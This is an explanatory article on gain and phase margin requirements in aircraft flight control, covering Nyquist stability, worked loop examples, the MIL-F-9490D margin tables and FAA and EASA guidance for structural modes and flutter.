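# Gain and phase margin requirements in flight control specifications

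## What gain margin and phase margin measure

Gain margin and phase margin measure how far a feedback system is from instability. A feedback system measures its output and corrects it based on the difference from the desired value, as an autopilot does with an aircraft's heading. Gain margin is how much the strength of the correction can change before the system starts to oscillate or diverge, and phase margin is how much the timing can change. Flight control specifications set minimum values for both, typically 6 decibels (dB) and 45 degrees.

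Engineers require gain and phase margins because they design a controller on a mathematical model that never exactly matches the real aircraft. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) classes both margins among the "safety factors" that control engineers use to cover this mismatch. A minimum margin is therefore a robustness requirement, meaning that the system must keep working under variations of a stated kind and size. Whether anyone could write rules of that form for artificial intelligence depends first on what the two margins measure in an aircraft.

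### Feedback and delay in an aircraft

In the loop that steadies an aircraft in pitch, a gyroscope senses how fast the nose is rising or falling. A computer compares this rate with the rate the pilot has asked for and calculates a deflection of the elevator, the movable surface at the tail. A hydraulic actuator moves the elevator, the airframe responds, and the gyroscope senses the new rate. Engineers call such a loop a stability augmentation system when its purpose is to damp or stabilise the aircraft's motion.

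Every stage of the control loop takes time. The sensor filters its signal, the computer samples and calculates, the actuator has to move a surface against the airflow, and the airframe has inertia. Suppose the nose is swinging up and down once a second. A push that opposes the motion immediately takes energy out of the swing. If the same push arrives half a second late, the nose has already reversed, so the push adds energy to the swing even though its size and intended direction were correct.

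MIT OpenCourseWare's *Stability*, a textbook chapter on electronic feedback systems, describes the problem as overcorrection. Delay around the loop makes a strong controller correct too much, and if each overcorrection is larger than the error that prompted it, the oscillation grows until a nonlinear part limits it, such as an actuator reaching the end of its travel. The system then either stays stuck at its limit or settles into a limit cycle, an oscillation of fixed size.

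Engineers express delay as phase, an angle in which 360 degrees is one full cycle of the oscillation. A fixed delay is a larger phase angle in a fast oscillation than in a slow one. For example, a delay of 0.1 seconds is 18 degrees when each cycle takes 2 seconds, and 180 degrees when each cycle takes 0.2 seconds. So a loop can correct slow errors well and still drive a fast oscillation.

### Nyquist's condition

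In 1932, Harry Nyquist, an engineer at the Bell telephone company, published the stability test that engineers still use, originally for amplifiers. The idea is to cut the loop at one point, feed a steady sine wave into one side of the cut and look at what returns on the other. If the returning wave has the same size and timing as the one that went in, the oscillation would continue by itself with the two ends joined and the source removed.

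A correction has the opposite sign to the error, which already amounts to half a cycle. The returning wave therefore lines up with the original when the components of the loop add another half cycle, a lag of 180 degrees. Write L for the factor by which the components multiply the wave, as a complex number whose magnitude is the change in size and whose angle is the shift in phase. A self-sustaining oscillation then needs a frequency at which

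L = −1.

In most loops, the returning wave gets smaller and lags more as the frequency rises. The loop is stable if, at the frequency where the lag reaches 180 degrees, the wave comes back smaller than it went in. MIT OpenCourseWare gives this rule for loops in which the lag passes 180 degrees only once and no part is unstable by itself.

Outside those conditions the rule can mislead. The loop 3(s + 6)²/(s(s + 1)²), where s is the frequency variable, is stable even though it returns a wave twelve times larger and exactly in step at 2 radians per second. It becomes unstable if the gain *falls* by a factor of between 4.5 and 12. Nyquist's full criterion handles such cases by plotting L in the complex plane over all frequencies and counting how often the curve winds around the point −1. A change of gain stretches or shrinks the curve, and a change of phase rotates it. The gain margin is the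 amount of stretching or shrinking that brings the curve onto −1, and the phase margin is the amount of rotation that does so.

### The definitions

Loop gain is the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies a signal at a given frequency. Engineers express changes in gain in decibels, 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so that successive changes can be added instead of multiplied. Doubling the gain is +6.02 dB, halving it is −6.02 dB, and a factor of ten is 20 dB. A 6 dB change is not unusual in flight, because the force on a control surface grows with the square of airspeed. If the computer's settings stay fixed, a 41 percent increase in speed doubles the loop gain.

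The crossover frequency is the frequency at which the loop gain equals 1. It indicates how fast the loop responds. MIT OpenCourseWare approximates the rise time, in seconds, after a sudden command as 0.6 to 2.2 divided by the crossover frequency in radians per second. At 3 radians per second, the rise time is about 0.2 to 0.7 seconds.

Gain margin is the smallest change in loop gain, at nominal phase, that makes the loop unstable. "Nominal" means the best available estimate or measurement of the system. Seiler and colleagues define an upper gain margin, which is a factor above 1, and a lower gain margin, which is a factor below 1. The loop is stable for every gain between them. The upper margin is infinite if no increase in gain destabilises the loop, and the lower margin is zero if no reduction does.

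Phase margin is the smallest change in loop phase, at nominal gain, that makes the loop unstable. For a loop with one crossover, it is 180 degrees minus the phase lag at the crossover frequency. FBSwiki's *Frequency Domain Analysis*, the companion page to a textbook on feedback, defines delay margin as the smallest time delay that makes the system unstable. With one crossover, delay margin equals the phase margin in radians divided by the crossover frequency.

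Phase margin alone can be misleading when a loop has more than one crossover. An airframe has structural modes, in which it bends and twists at its natural frequencies, and one of these can raise the loop gain above 1 again well beyond the main crossover. Suppose a loop has a phase margin of 45 degrees at 3 radians per second and 60 degrees at 30 radians per second. An extra delay of 0.035 seconds would use up the 60-degree margin, while it would take 0.26 seconds to use up the 45-degree margin.

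Both margins vary one quantity and hold the other at its nominal value, so neither covers gain and phase that change together.

### A worked example

The simplest loop that shows all of this is an autopilot that holds a bank angle. The computer commands a rate of roll proportional to the error in the angle: w radians per second of roll for each radian of error. The angle is the accumulated roll rate, which makes the airframe an integrator, 1/s in the usual notation. Sensor, computer and actuator together add a delay of T seconds, written e^(−sT). The loop is

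L(s) = w e^(−sT) / s.

Without the delay it cannot oscillate. The error decays steadily, and with w = 3 it is down to 5 percent after one second.

The margins can be found by feeding in a sine wave of frequency Ω, in radians per second. The integrator multiplies the wave's amplitude by w/Ω and makes it lag by 90 degrees. The time delay T leaves the amplitude unchanged and adds a lag of ΩT radians.

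The loop gain w/Ω equals 1 when Ω = w, so w is the crossover frequency. The lag there is 90 degrees plus wT, with wT converted to degrees, and what remains up to 180 degrees is the phase margin:

phase margin = 90° − wT (in degrees).

For the gain margin, look for the frequency at which the lag is 180 degrees. The delay has to supply the 90 degrees that the integrator does not, so ΩT = π/2 and Ω = π/(2T). At that frequency the loop gain is w/Ω = 2wT/π, and the factor that would raise it to 1 is

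gain margin = (π/2) / (wT).

The lag reaches equivalent angles again at higher frequencies, but the loop gain is smaller there, so the first occurrence sets the limit. The delay margin is the phase margin in radians divided by w, or π/(2w) − T. All three margins depend on how much of the available delay is already present in the loop.

If wT = π/4, the phase margin is 90 − 45 = 45 degrees and the gain margin is exactly 2, or 6.02 dB. With w = 3 radians per second, the delay T and the delay margin are both 0.26 seconds, so the loop contains half the delay that would destabilise it. Other delays, with w still at 3, give these values.

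| Delay T (s) | Phase margin | Gain margin | Gain margin (dB) | Delay margin (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 67.5° | 4 | 12.0 | 0.39 |
| 0.17 | 60° | 3 | 9.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.26 | 45° | 2 | 6.0 | 0.26 |
| 0.35 | 30° | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.17 |
| 0.52 | 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the bank angle oscillates forever with a period of 2.1 seconds, four times the delay. The integrator shifts the signal by a quarter of a cycle, the delay shifts it by another quarter, and the sign of the correction shifts it by the remaining half.

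The example also shows that raising the gain reduces both margins. Doubling the gain of the 45-degree loop raises w to 6 and wT to π/2, which leaves no gain margin or phase margin. A higher gain moves the crossover to a higher frequency, where the same delay adds more phase lag. The course notes *Stability margins* show the same effect from 10 dB of extra gain in a loop without pure delay.

The usual requirements of 6 dB and 45 degrees fall on one row of the table by coincidence. The row gives a sense of how large the two numbers are, but it does not explain how they got into the specifications. In this loop the phase margin determines the gain margin, which is 90 / (90 − phase margin), but this is not true of loops in general. The loop in *Stability margins*, an integrator with two further lags, has a phase margin of about 45 degrees, and its gain can rise by a factor of 11, or 20.8 dB,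 before it goes unstable. Seiler and colleagues work through a loop with an upper gain margin of 3.6, about 11 dB, but a phase margin of only 29.1 degrees, so it would meet a 6 dB requirement but not a 45 degree one. In their calculation the phase limit is at 1.78 radians per second and the gain limit at 3.16, so the two margins test the model at different frequencies.

### Why flight control counts margins in both directions

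Reducing the gain does not destabilize the bank-angle loop. The autopilot becomes sluggish and the margins grow, and at zero gain the autopilot has no effect. Many textbooks therefore define gain margin only as the *increase* in gain that causes instability.

Some aircraft are unstable without feedback. Designers accept this instability for agility or lower drag, and the feedback system must then correct every disturbance before it grows. Jared Grauer of NASA's Langley Research Center has examined how much robustness is achievable for two experimental aircraft, the X-29 and the X-59, and how difficult it is to meet the traditional margin specifications with unstable airframes.

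The simplest case, from MIT OpenCourseWare, is the loop a/(s − 1). The factor 1/(s − 1) represents a deviation that, without feedback, grows at a rate equal to its size, doubling every 0.7 seconds. Feedback of strength a subtracts a times the deviation from that rate. The net rate is then (1 − a) times the deviation, so the deviation shrinks only if a is greater than 1. With a = 2 the loop is stable, and halving the gain brings it to the edge of instability, so its lower gain margin is 0.5, or −6 dB.

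Without delay, this loop stays stable however much the gain is raised, but a delay sets an upper limit, as it did before. With a = 2 and a delay of 0.34 seconds, that limit is a factor of 2, so the gain can rise or fall by up to 6 dB. The phase margin is 26 degrees, compared with 45 for the bank-angle loop with the same upper gain margin. Even without delay it would be only 60 degrees, compared with 90 for the integrator, because the unstable airframe itself reduces the phase margin.

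Gain can fall in service when the aircraft slows down and its control surfaces produce less force. For large motions, an actuator that reaches a limit and moves less than the computer commands has much the same effect as a lower gain. Flight control specifications therefore state the gain margin with a plus-or-minus sign, to cover decreases as well as increases.

Specifications also put a plus-or-minus sign in front of the phase margin, though a single number covers both lag and lead. Seiler and colleagues show that a given phase lag destabilises a loop if and only if an equal phase lead does. Lag is the more familiar danger because processors and filters produce it, but the real loop may also have less lag than the model predicts.

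### Phase margin and the behaviour of the aircraft

A margin measures how much a control loop could change before becoming unstable. It also indicates how the aircraft behaves without that change, because a loop close to instability oscillates before it settles. Engineers describe this behavior with the damping ratio, ζ, which is 0 for an oscillation that never dies away and 1 for a response that just avoids oscillating.

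The standard case is the second-order loop

L(s) = ωₙ² / (s(s + 2ζωₙ)),

which behaves, once closed, like a weight on a spring with damping ratio ζ and natural frequency ωₙ. The lecture notes *Gain and Phase margins* start from this loop and find the frequency at which its gain is 1. The square of that frequency is ωₙ² times (√(1 + 4ζ⁴) − 2ζ²). Adding up the lag there and subtracting it from 180 degrees gives

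phase margin = arctan( 2ζ / √(√(1 + 4ζ⁴) − 2ζ²) ).

For a phase margin of 45 degrees, the arctangent's argument must be 1. The equation then reduces to 32ζ⁴ = 1, which gives a damping ratio of 0.42.

Overshoot, the amount by which the response to a sudden command passes its target, depends only on the damping ratio ζ. It equals exp(−πζ/√(1 − ζ²)), which is 23 percent for ζ = 0.42. A pilot who commands a 10-degree change first gets 12.3 degrees, then a swing to about half a degree below the target, then very little further oscillation. The lecture slides *Phase Margin for 2nd-Order System* simplify the relation between phase margin and damping ratio to a rule of thumb, phase margin ≈ 100ζ. For a phase margin of 45 degrees, this gives a damping ratio of 0.45 and an overshoot of 21 percent, which is accurate enough for a first design.

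The second-order loop has no finite gain margin because its phase lag approaches 180 degrees but never reaches it. This makes it a poor model of an aircraft, but according to MIT OpenCourseWare, its damping figures are a good approximation for real loops under two conditions. The loop gain should fall in inverse proportion to frequency from a tenth of the crossover frequency up to the next feature of the loop, and other components should add some lag near crossover. The bank-angle loop meets both conditions. At wT = π/4, its slowest-decaying oscillation has a damping ratio of 0.38 and its overshoot is about 29 percent. The second-order figures of 0.42 and 23 percent are close but slightly optimistic.

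A small phase margin also amplifies disturbances near the crossover frequency. MIT OpenCourseWare estimates the peak of the closed-loop response, relative to its value for slow signals, as roughly 1 divided by the sine of the phase margin. For a phase margin of 45 degrees, the estimate is 1.4, and the true value is between about 1.3 and 1.5 unless the gain margin is very small.

A pilot can feel a loss of phase margin as greater overshoot. In the second-order loop, a phase margin of 60 degrees gives an overshoot of 9 percent, 45 degrees gives 23 percent, and 30 degrees gives 42 percent. An aircraft that meets a 45-degree requirement in analysis and then loses 15 degrees to unmodelled delay is still stable, but its nose swings well past the attitude the pilot commanded.

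## What the military specification requires

The 6 dB gain margin and 45-degree phase margin appear in the U.S. Air Force's *Flight Control Systems* (1975), a general specification for piloted aircraft that engineers usually call MIL-F-9490D. The Air Force wrote it for use in buying aircraft, and it covers every component that carries a command from the pilot or a sensor to the control surfaces. Its three paragraphs on stability are numbered 3.1.3.6 to 3.1.3.6.2.

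Any flight control system that uses feedback has to satisfy the gain and phase margin requirements. Normally the contractor meets a table of fixed margins. If the office buying the aircraft approves, the contractor may instead derive margins from an analysis of how much its own system is likely to vary. In both cases, a contractor that shows compliance by calculation has to include the major nonlinearities, such as actuator speed limits and slack in linkages, because they can make a loop that is stable for medium-sized motions oscillate in very small or very large ones.

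### Margins by frequency and airspeed

The fixed margins depend on how fast the aircraft is flying and on the frequency of the motion that might become unstable.

| Frequency of the mode | Below minimum operational airspeed | Operational airspeeds | Limit airspeed | 1.15 × limit airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 Hz | 6 dB, no phase requirement | ±4.5 dB, ±30° | ±3 dB, ±20° | Stable at nominal gain and phase |
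| 0.06 Hz to first structural mode | 6 dB, no phase requirement | ±6 dB, ±45° | ±4.5 dB, ±30° | Stable at nominal gain and phase |
| Above first structural mode | 6 dB, no phase requirement | ±8 dB, ±60° | ±6 dB, ±45° | Stable at nominal gain and phase |

A mode is a characteristic motion of the aircraft with its control system on. Feedback affects the mode's frequency, so redesigning the controller can move the mode from one row to another.

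One cycle of an oscillation at 0.06 Hz takes about 17 seconds. Slower motions include the phugoid, in which an aircraft trades height for speed and back. At 100 metres per second, each phugoid cycle takes about 45 seconds. The middle row covers most of the pitching, rolling and yawing motions that stability augmentation is designed to control. The structural modes have higher frequencies.

A gain change of 4.5 dB is a factor of 1.68, 6 dB is a factor of 2, and 8 dB is a factor of 2.51. In the operational range, the gain in the middle row may double or halve, and the gain in the bottom row may rise to 2.5 times its nominal value or fall to 40 percent of it. The Air Force set the larger margins because models and tests become less accurate at high frequencies.

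Limit airspeed is the highest speed for which the structure is designed, and it lies above the operational range. At limit airspeed, each row of the table requires only the margins that the row above it requires in normal operation, and the top row requires 3 dB and 20 degrees. At 15 percent above limit airspeed, no margin is required, and the loop only has to be stable if the aircraft behaves exactly as predicted.

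### What counts as unstable

The contractor applies the gain or phase variation to the loop and observes the resulting motion. The motion does not have to die away completely. Slack in a linkage can keep a control surface oscillating slightly, and another paragraph of the specification limits the size of such residual oscillations. Only an oscillation above this limit counts as instability when the contractor measures gain margin.

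With the gain or phase shifted, the aircraft may diverge without oscillating, for example by rolling gradually into a steeper bank, as long as the divergence stays within the limits of the military flying qualities specifications. Autopilot loops have no such allowance and must be stable for every motion larger than a permitted residual oscillation.

Applying this definition exactly requires measuring very small motions accurately. Two manufacturers checked the new specification against existing aircraft for the Air Force Flight Dynamics Laboratory's *Validation of MIL-F-9490D* (1977). Northrop, which used its YF-17 fighter prototype, reported that its flight-test instruments were too coarse to show whether the aircraft met the limit on residual oscillations. It also warned that the limit might be hard to meet at every speed and altitude in fighters, because they combine high gains with very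 effective control surfaces.

The contractor calculates margins from the nominal values at the time of verification, so the reference point moves as the contractor learns more about the aircraft. Suppose a contractor predicts that a loop's gain can rise by 7 dB before the loop goes unstable, and flight tests then show that the actual gain is 2 dB higher than predicted. The upper margin is now 5 dB, so the aircraft no longer meets a 6 dB requirement even though nobody has changed it.

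### One path at a time

Most aircraft have more than one feedback loop, so the specification applies its requirements to each path. A path consists of the elements that connect one sensor to one producer of force or moment, such as an elevator. Several loops may run inside the computer between the two, but they count as one path with a single requirement. The contractor varies the gain or phase of one path at a time while holding all the others at their nominal values.

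The YF-17 had at least two feedback paths in pitch. According to the Air Force Flight Dynamics Laboratory report, its electronic pitch system fed back both pitch rate and acceleration perpendicular to the wings, and both signals moved the same horizontal tail. A contractor checking such a system would vary each signal in turn, leaving the other unchanged.

Checking one path at a time keeps the work manageable, but it can make a system look more robust than it is. Suppose two paths drive one surface, and at some frequency each returns a wave in step with the original and 0.3 times its size. Together they return 0.6, and the system starts to oscillate at 1. If only one path gets stronger, it has to grow by a factor of 2.33, or 7.4 dB, before the sum reaches 1, so each path passes a 6 dB requirement. If both grow together, a factor of 1.67, or 4.4 dB, is enough. A tail more effective than the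 model predicted would strengthen both paths together.

### Margins on the ground, after wear and with the worst load

At zero airspeed, every loop needs a gain margin of at least 6 dB. This includes loops that do not depend on the airflow, such as the internal loop that moves an actuator to the position the computer commands. The table does not apply to those loops, so the zero-airspeed rule is their main protection.

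A parked aircraft can oscillate even without aerodynamic forces on its surfaces, as a B-52 bomber did during ground tests of an autopilot that let the pilot steer through the control column. When engineers first installed the equipment in one aircraft, the column began to oscillate at 4.2 Hz, and the oscillation grew until an automatic device disconnected the autopilot. The engineers fixed the problem by changing a filter to reduce the loop gain near that frequency and by moving the sensor that measured the pilot's force on the column.

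The manufacturer also runs wear tests, which simulate long use of the system. By the end of these tests, the margin at zero airspeed may have fallen by 1.5 dB, to 4.5 dB. That drop is equivalent to a 19 percent change in gain.

The margins in the table must hold under the most adverse loading, both throughout the operational envelope and during ground operations. The contractor must find the centre of gravity, mass distribution and combination of external stores, such as bombs and fuel tanks, that leave the smallest margin. A fighter may take off with full tanks and a heavy load and return with neither, so an average loading, though easier to analyse, would not cover the whole flight.

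### The contractor's own analysis

Instead of using the table, the contractor can base the margins on the differences it expects between its predictions or test results and the aircraft in service. The specification lists poorly understood dynamics, manufacturing tolerances, ageing, wear, maintenance and failures of noncritical material as sources of these differences. For each type of variation, the contractor chooses a probability that the real value will fall outside the assumed range, based on how critical the control function is. The buying office must approve the range. The resulting margins must be large enough for satisfactory operation across the fleet.

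Suppose three independent errors affect the gain of a pitch loop. Their standard deviations are 10 percent for the effectiveness of the tail, 5 percent for the actuator and linkage, and 3 percent for the sensor. In decibels these are 0.83, 0.42 and 0.26, and the standard deviation of the total is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.83² + 0.42² + 0.26²) ≈ 0.97 dB.

If the errors follow a normal distribution and the contractor accepts a 5 percent chance of exceeding the range, the margin is 1.96 times this figure, or 1.9 dB. For a function the aircraft depends on, the contractor might accept only a 1 in 10,000 chance, which raises the multiplier to 3.89 and the margin to 3.8 dB.

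The 1.9 dB result would not be acceptable, because margins derived from analysis may not be less than 50 percent of the fixed requirements. At operational airspeeds this floor is 2.25 dB and 15 degrees for the slowest motions, 3 dB and 22.5 degrees in the middle band, and 4 dB and 30 degrees above the first structural mode. Halving a margin in decibels takes the square root of the gain factor, so the contractor's middle-band loop must tolerate a 41 percent increase in gain instead of the doubling required by the table.

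The 3.8 dB result could be used if the buying office accepted the assumptions behind it. But if the true uncertainty in the tail's effectiveness were 20 percent, the same calculation would give 6.4 dB, more than the fixed requirement. The floor limits how far a contractor can reduce the margin by being too confident in its model.

### An invented fighter with a 5 Hz structural mode

For example, a fighter might operate between 130 and 600 knots and have a limit airspeed of 650 knots. With the control system on, its height oscillates at 0.02 Hz when the autopilot holds altitude, its nose oscillates in pitch at 0.5 Hz, and its first structural mode is at 5 Hz. A natural reading of the specification puts the first structural mode in the highest frequency band. The margins in the table then permit the following changes, with the phase requirement converted into a time delay at the frequency of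 each mode.

| Motion | Gain factor, 130–600 knots | Added delay, 130–600 knots | Gain factor, 650 knots | Added delay, 650 knots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height, 0.02 Hz | 0.60 to 1.68 | 4.2 s | 0.71 to 1.41 | 2.8 s |
| Pitch, 0.5 Hz | 0.50 to 2.00 | 0.25 s | 0.60 to 1.68 | 0.17 s |
| First structural mode, 5 Hz | 0.40 to 2.51 | 0.033 s | 0.50 to 2.00 | 0.025 s |

The phase requirement is strictest for the structural mode, but the required margin there corresponds to the shortest delay. A designer who relies on correct timing to keep a structural mode stable can therefore tolerate very little extra delay.

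The recommended practice for higher-frequency modes was to keep the loop gain below 1 at those frequencies, which engineers call gain stabilisation. No phase shift can then destabilise the mode, so the phase requirement is met automatically.

Suppose that in this fighter the loop gain reaches a peak of 0.5 at 5 Hz, and that the pitch motion has a phase margin of 47 degrees with the crossover frequency at 0.5 Hz. The pitch motion passes. The structural mode has a gain margin of only 6 dB, and it needs 8. The designer can add a filter that weakens signals around 5 Hz, such as

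F(s) = (s² + 2ζωs + ω²) / (s² + ωs + ω²),

with ω set to 5 Hz, or 31.4 radians per second. At that frequency the filter multiplies the signal by 2ζ. Setting 2ζ to 0.79 removes the missing 2 dB. The filter also adds about 1.2 degrees of lag at 0.5 Hz, which leaves a phase margin of just under 46 degrees, so the aircraft now complies in both bands. A more cautious designer might want to halve the gain at 5 Hz. That filter adds 2.9 degrees of lag at 0.5 Hz, and the pitch motion drops to 44 degrees and fails.

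The required gain margin can change with the aircraft's loading. If heavy stores under the wings lower the first structural mode from 5 to 4 Hz, any other mode between those frequencies moves into the highest frequency band and needs 8 dB instead of 6.

The check above limit airspeed is at 748 knots, 15 percent faster than the 650-knot limit. If the control gains stay fixed, this increase in speed raises the loop gain by 32 percent, or 2.4 dB. A pitch loop with exactly the required 4.5 dB of gain margin at 650 knots would have about 2 dB left at 748 knots if nothing else about the aircraft changed. The structure and the airflow may both behave differently at such speeds, so the contractor has to analyse the condition separately.

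### Earlier and later military documents

The Air Force issued MIL-F-9490D on 6 June 1975, after a three-year programme to rewrite revision C, which dated from 13 March 1964. The Navy had its own specifications. *Flight Control Systems* (1955) covered the design, installation and testing of flight controls in general and replaced SR-169A. *Control and Stabilization Systems* (1962) covered automatic control and stabilisation and replaced a version from March 1955.

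The 1977 check for the Air Force Flight Dynamics Laboratory shows how the 1975 margins compared with aircraft designed under the older rules. Northrop had designed the YF-17 to revision C, with some deviations that the Air Force allowed for a prototype. Lockheed had designed the C-5A, a large military transport, to its own specification based on revision C. Each company went through the new document paragraph by paragraph and recorded whether its aircraft met each requirement and whether the requirement was reasonable.

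Northrop and Lockheed disagreed about the stability margin requirement. Northrop rated it good as it stood, although the YF-17 complied only in part, while Lockheed rated it too strict even though the C-5A complied in full. Both companies approved of the paragraph on sensitivity analysis. The report does not reconcile their differing views on the margins. Two aircraft are a small sample, but the results suggest that the margins were achievable for a transport and harder to meet for a high-performance fighter. They do not show whether revision C already contained the same numbers, because both designs descended from it and only one complied in full.

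Northrop attributed most of the YF-17's shortfalls to the aircraft being a prototype. For the stability margins, it also recommended more research using real-time simulation of structural modes coupled to the control augmentation system, so it was at least partly concerned with the high frequencies, where the table requires the largest margins. Across the whole specification, Northrop accepted 183 of 249 requirements as written and Lockheed accepted 235 of 330, so objections to individual paragraphs were common.

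Responsibility for new designs later passed to industry. SAE International, an engineering standards body, published AS94900 (*Aerospace ...*) on 6 July 2007. The standard covers the flight control systems of piloted military aircraft, and SAE International lists a table of gain and phase margin requirements among its contents.

The Department of Defense's *Flight Control Systems* (2008), numbered MIL-DTL-9490E, replaced MIL-F-9490D on 22 April 2008 and extended its use from the Air Force to all military departments. It became inactive for new design the same day, with an instruction to use AS94900 for new aircraft. It remains useful for existing aircraft, and the Department of Defense validated it again in April 2019 and did the same for the U.S. Navy specification of 1962 that July. SAE has since replaced the 2007 edition of AS94900.

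A specification tells a manufacturer what to build. The U.S. military decides separately whether the finished aircraft is safe to fly, using MIL-HDBK-516, its handbook of airworthiness certification criteria. The handbook gives guidance and does not bind a contractor by itself. Reviewers first agree which criteria apply to the aircraft and then examine the evidence for each one. If a stability margin is below the usual figure, they assess the risk, and the responsible authority can accept it or restrict how the aircraft flies.

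## What civil certification and space standards require

The military specification is part of a purchase, so the buyer sets the margins and the contractor has to meet them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) don't buy the civil aircraft they approve. They decide whether a design is safe enough to carry the public, and their regulations mostly state a result that the design has to achieve. The manufacturer shows that the design achieves it through a means of compliance, which is a method the authority accepts.

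Three regulations for large transport aircraft apply to feedback loops: 25.671 on control systems, 25.672 on stability augmentation and 25.629 on structural stability. The American and European codes use the same paragraph numbers. None of the three specifies a gain or phase margin. The FAA gives margins in its guidance on 25.629, but only for structural modes, and EASA agrees on them with the manufacturer of each aircraft.

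### Flight controls without a numerical margin

Under 25.671, a flight control system must work with "the ease, smoothness, and positiveness appropriate to its function". In *Control Systems—General*, its draft guidance on this rule, the FAA says a pilot should not encounter sudden changes in force or gain that lead to over-control or to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's own corrections keep the aircraft oscillating. Manufacturers typically check this in flight tests.

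A flight test of this kind shows how the aircraft behaves with its actual gain and delay. A margin requirement also covers how it would behave with its gain doubled or its phase shifted. A transport whose pitch loop has a phase margin of 30 degrees would fail the military requirement of 45 degrees at operational speeds, but 25.671 contains no figure that rules it out. A test pilot might still reject it, because its response to a sudden command could overshoot by about 40 percent.

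The figures that do accompany 25.671 concern failures. Control systems have jammed in service about once in every 1 to 10 million flight hours, and civil authorities call a failure "extremely improbable" if it happens less than once in a billion. The FAA therefore has manufacturers consider jams at any position the controls are expected to reach in 1,000 random flights. A jam at a more extreme position would require both a one-in-a-million jam and a one-in-a-thousand control position, which gives a combined probability of one in a billion.

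The European versions of these rules, CS 25.671 and 25.672, also give no gain or phase figure. EASA's *CS 25.671 General* requires an aircraft to remain controllable if all its engines fail, and to warn the crew when the controls are near the limit of what they can do. CS 25.672 requires enough control for continued safe flight and landing after a stability augmentation system fails.

### 6 dB and 60 degrees for structural modes

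Civil rule 25.629 prohibits flutter, an oscillation in which a bending or twisting structure draws energy from the airflow. It also prohibits a similar oscillation that a feedback system can cause if its sensors pick up the bending of the airframe and its actuators reinforce it.

This rule has long set its safety margin in airspeed. The FAA's *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024), its current guidance on 25.629, traces the rule to a 1931 requirement that no surface show "any signs of flutter or appreciable vibration". In the mid-1940s the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then made the American rules, added a factor of 1.2 on airspeed, enough to cover a 44 percent increase in aerodynamic force, to allow for errors in airframe stiffness.

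EASA's *CS 25.601 General*, the part of the European code that contains 25.629, now requires freedom from flutter up to 15 percent above the design dive speed, where the aerodynamic force is 32 percent greater. The design dive speed is the civil counterpart of the military limit airspeed. The rule also requires "a proper margin of stability" at all speeds up to the design dive speed, but does not give its size.

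For the structure itself, both authorities express this margin as damping. Engineers calculate the damping of each structural mode at increasing airspeeds. In one accepted method, every significant mode must be stable up to the design dive speed without structural damping, which comes from friction inside the structure. Between that speed and 1.15 times that speed, engineers may assume structural damping of 1.5 percent of critical damping, the minimum that prevents oscillation.

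The FAA's *AC 25.629-1B* (2014) set no minimum gain or phase margin for the feedback loop. Manufacturers had to include the control system in their flutter analysis, and to test the actuators if the analysis predicted harmful coupling with the structure. In the 2024 edition, the FAA added that each structural mode should have a gain margin of at least 6 dB and, separately, a phase margin of at least ±60 degrees.

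These margins apply to one feedback loop at a time, with the aircraft in its normal condition, at all speeds up to the design dive speed. Above that speed, both may shrink linearly to zero at 1.15 times the design dive speed, where the loop only has to be stable at nominal gain and phase. For a transport with a design dive speed of 400 knots, the requirement is 6 dB and 60 degrees up to 400 knots, 3 dB and 30 degrees at 430 knots, and only stability at 460 knots. If the wing bends at 3 Hz, 60 degrees corresponds to an extra delay of 0.056 seconds.

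Some control laws operate only in part of the flight envelope, for example with the flaps extended. For these laws, the manufacturer may hold the full margins only up to the law's maximum design speed. The required margins fall to zero at a higher speed, calculated by adding 25 feet per second (about 15 knots) to the design speed and increasing the total by 15 percent. A law designed for speeds up to 200 knots would have to be stable up to 247 knots.

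The guidance specifies no stability margin for an aircraft with a failure. If a failure significantly changes the gain or phase and is not extremely improbable, the manufacturer has to show that the aircraft remains stable, but not that it has a further 6 dB of margin.

Manufacturers can often meet both margins with the gain stabilisation recommended for military aircraft, using filters to keep the loop gain below 0.5 at every structural frequency. The 60-degree phase margin matters most for systems whose loop gain exceeds 1 at a structural mode, such as those designed to damp wing bending.

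### The legal status of the civil figures

An advisory circular does not have the force of law, so a manufacturer may use criteria other than 6 dB and 60 degrees if it gives a technical justification. Following the circular does not guarantee approval either, because the FAA can require more evidence if it learns that the aircraft would still violate the regulation. By contrast, a military contractor that meets the table in MIL-F-9490D has met the stability margin requirement.

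*Aeroelastic certification with EASA* (Garcia, 2026) reports that EASA requires the same margins, 6 dB and ±60 degrees. The agency sets them through a certification review item, a document that records how it and one manufacturer will settle a particular issue. EASA has not put these figures in its general guidance. The paragraph on automatic control systems in its published means of compliance closely follows the FAA's 2014 text and contains no gain or phase margin.

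Approving a large aircraft takes about five years, according to Garcia, who works on structures at EASA. The manufacturer may produce 1,500 certification documents, and the agency may review between 40 and 70 percent of them. The published European rules don't include the 60-degree requirement, but a manufacturer will learn of it during certification, well before it finishes the design.

### Fly-by-wire and systems that control flutter

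In a fly-by-wire aircraft, electrical signals connect the pilot's controls to the actuators, usually through computers that also apply feedback. Regulators did not anticipate many features of these systems when they wrote the civil regulations. When a design has such a feature, the authority can write a special condition, an additional rule for that design. The FAA (1998) asked an advisory committee to review sections 25.671 and 25.672 and the policy that had developed through special conditions for fly-by-wire and active flight controls.

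Rules for electronic flight controls also set numerical limits on speed and the probability of failure. In another document from 1998, the FAA describes additional regulations in which the required speed margin after a failure depends on the failure's probability.

The same approach underlies the FAA's *Active Flight Controls* (1983), which covered stability augmentation, systems that reduce the load on the wings and systems that suppress flutter. With a flutter suppression system working, the aircraft had to be free of flutter up to 1.2 times its design dive speed. What it had to achieve with the system off depended on reliability:

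| Chance of losing the system in flight | Flutter-free speed with the system off |
|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100,000 per flight hour | 1.2 × design dive speed |
| 1 in 100,000 per flight hour or less | Design dive speed |
| Extremely improbable | No requirement |

Unless its loss was extremely improbable, a flutter suppression system could therefore provide only the extra 20 percent of speed, and the airframe had to be free of flutter up to the design dive speed without it. The circular set no gain or phase margin for the working system, but it required manufacturers to account for the actuators' speed and travel limits and to show stability during hard manoeuvres and in gusts, when an actuator is more likely to reach those limits. The FAA cancelled the circular on 12 July 2017.

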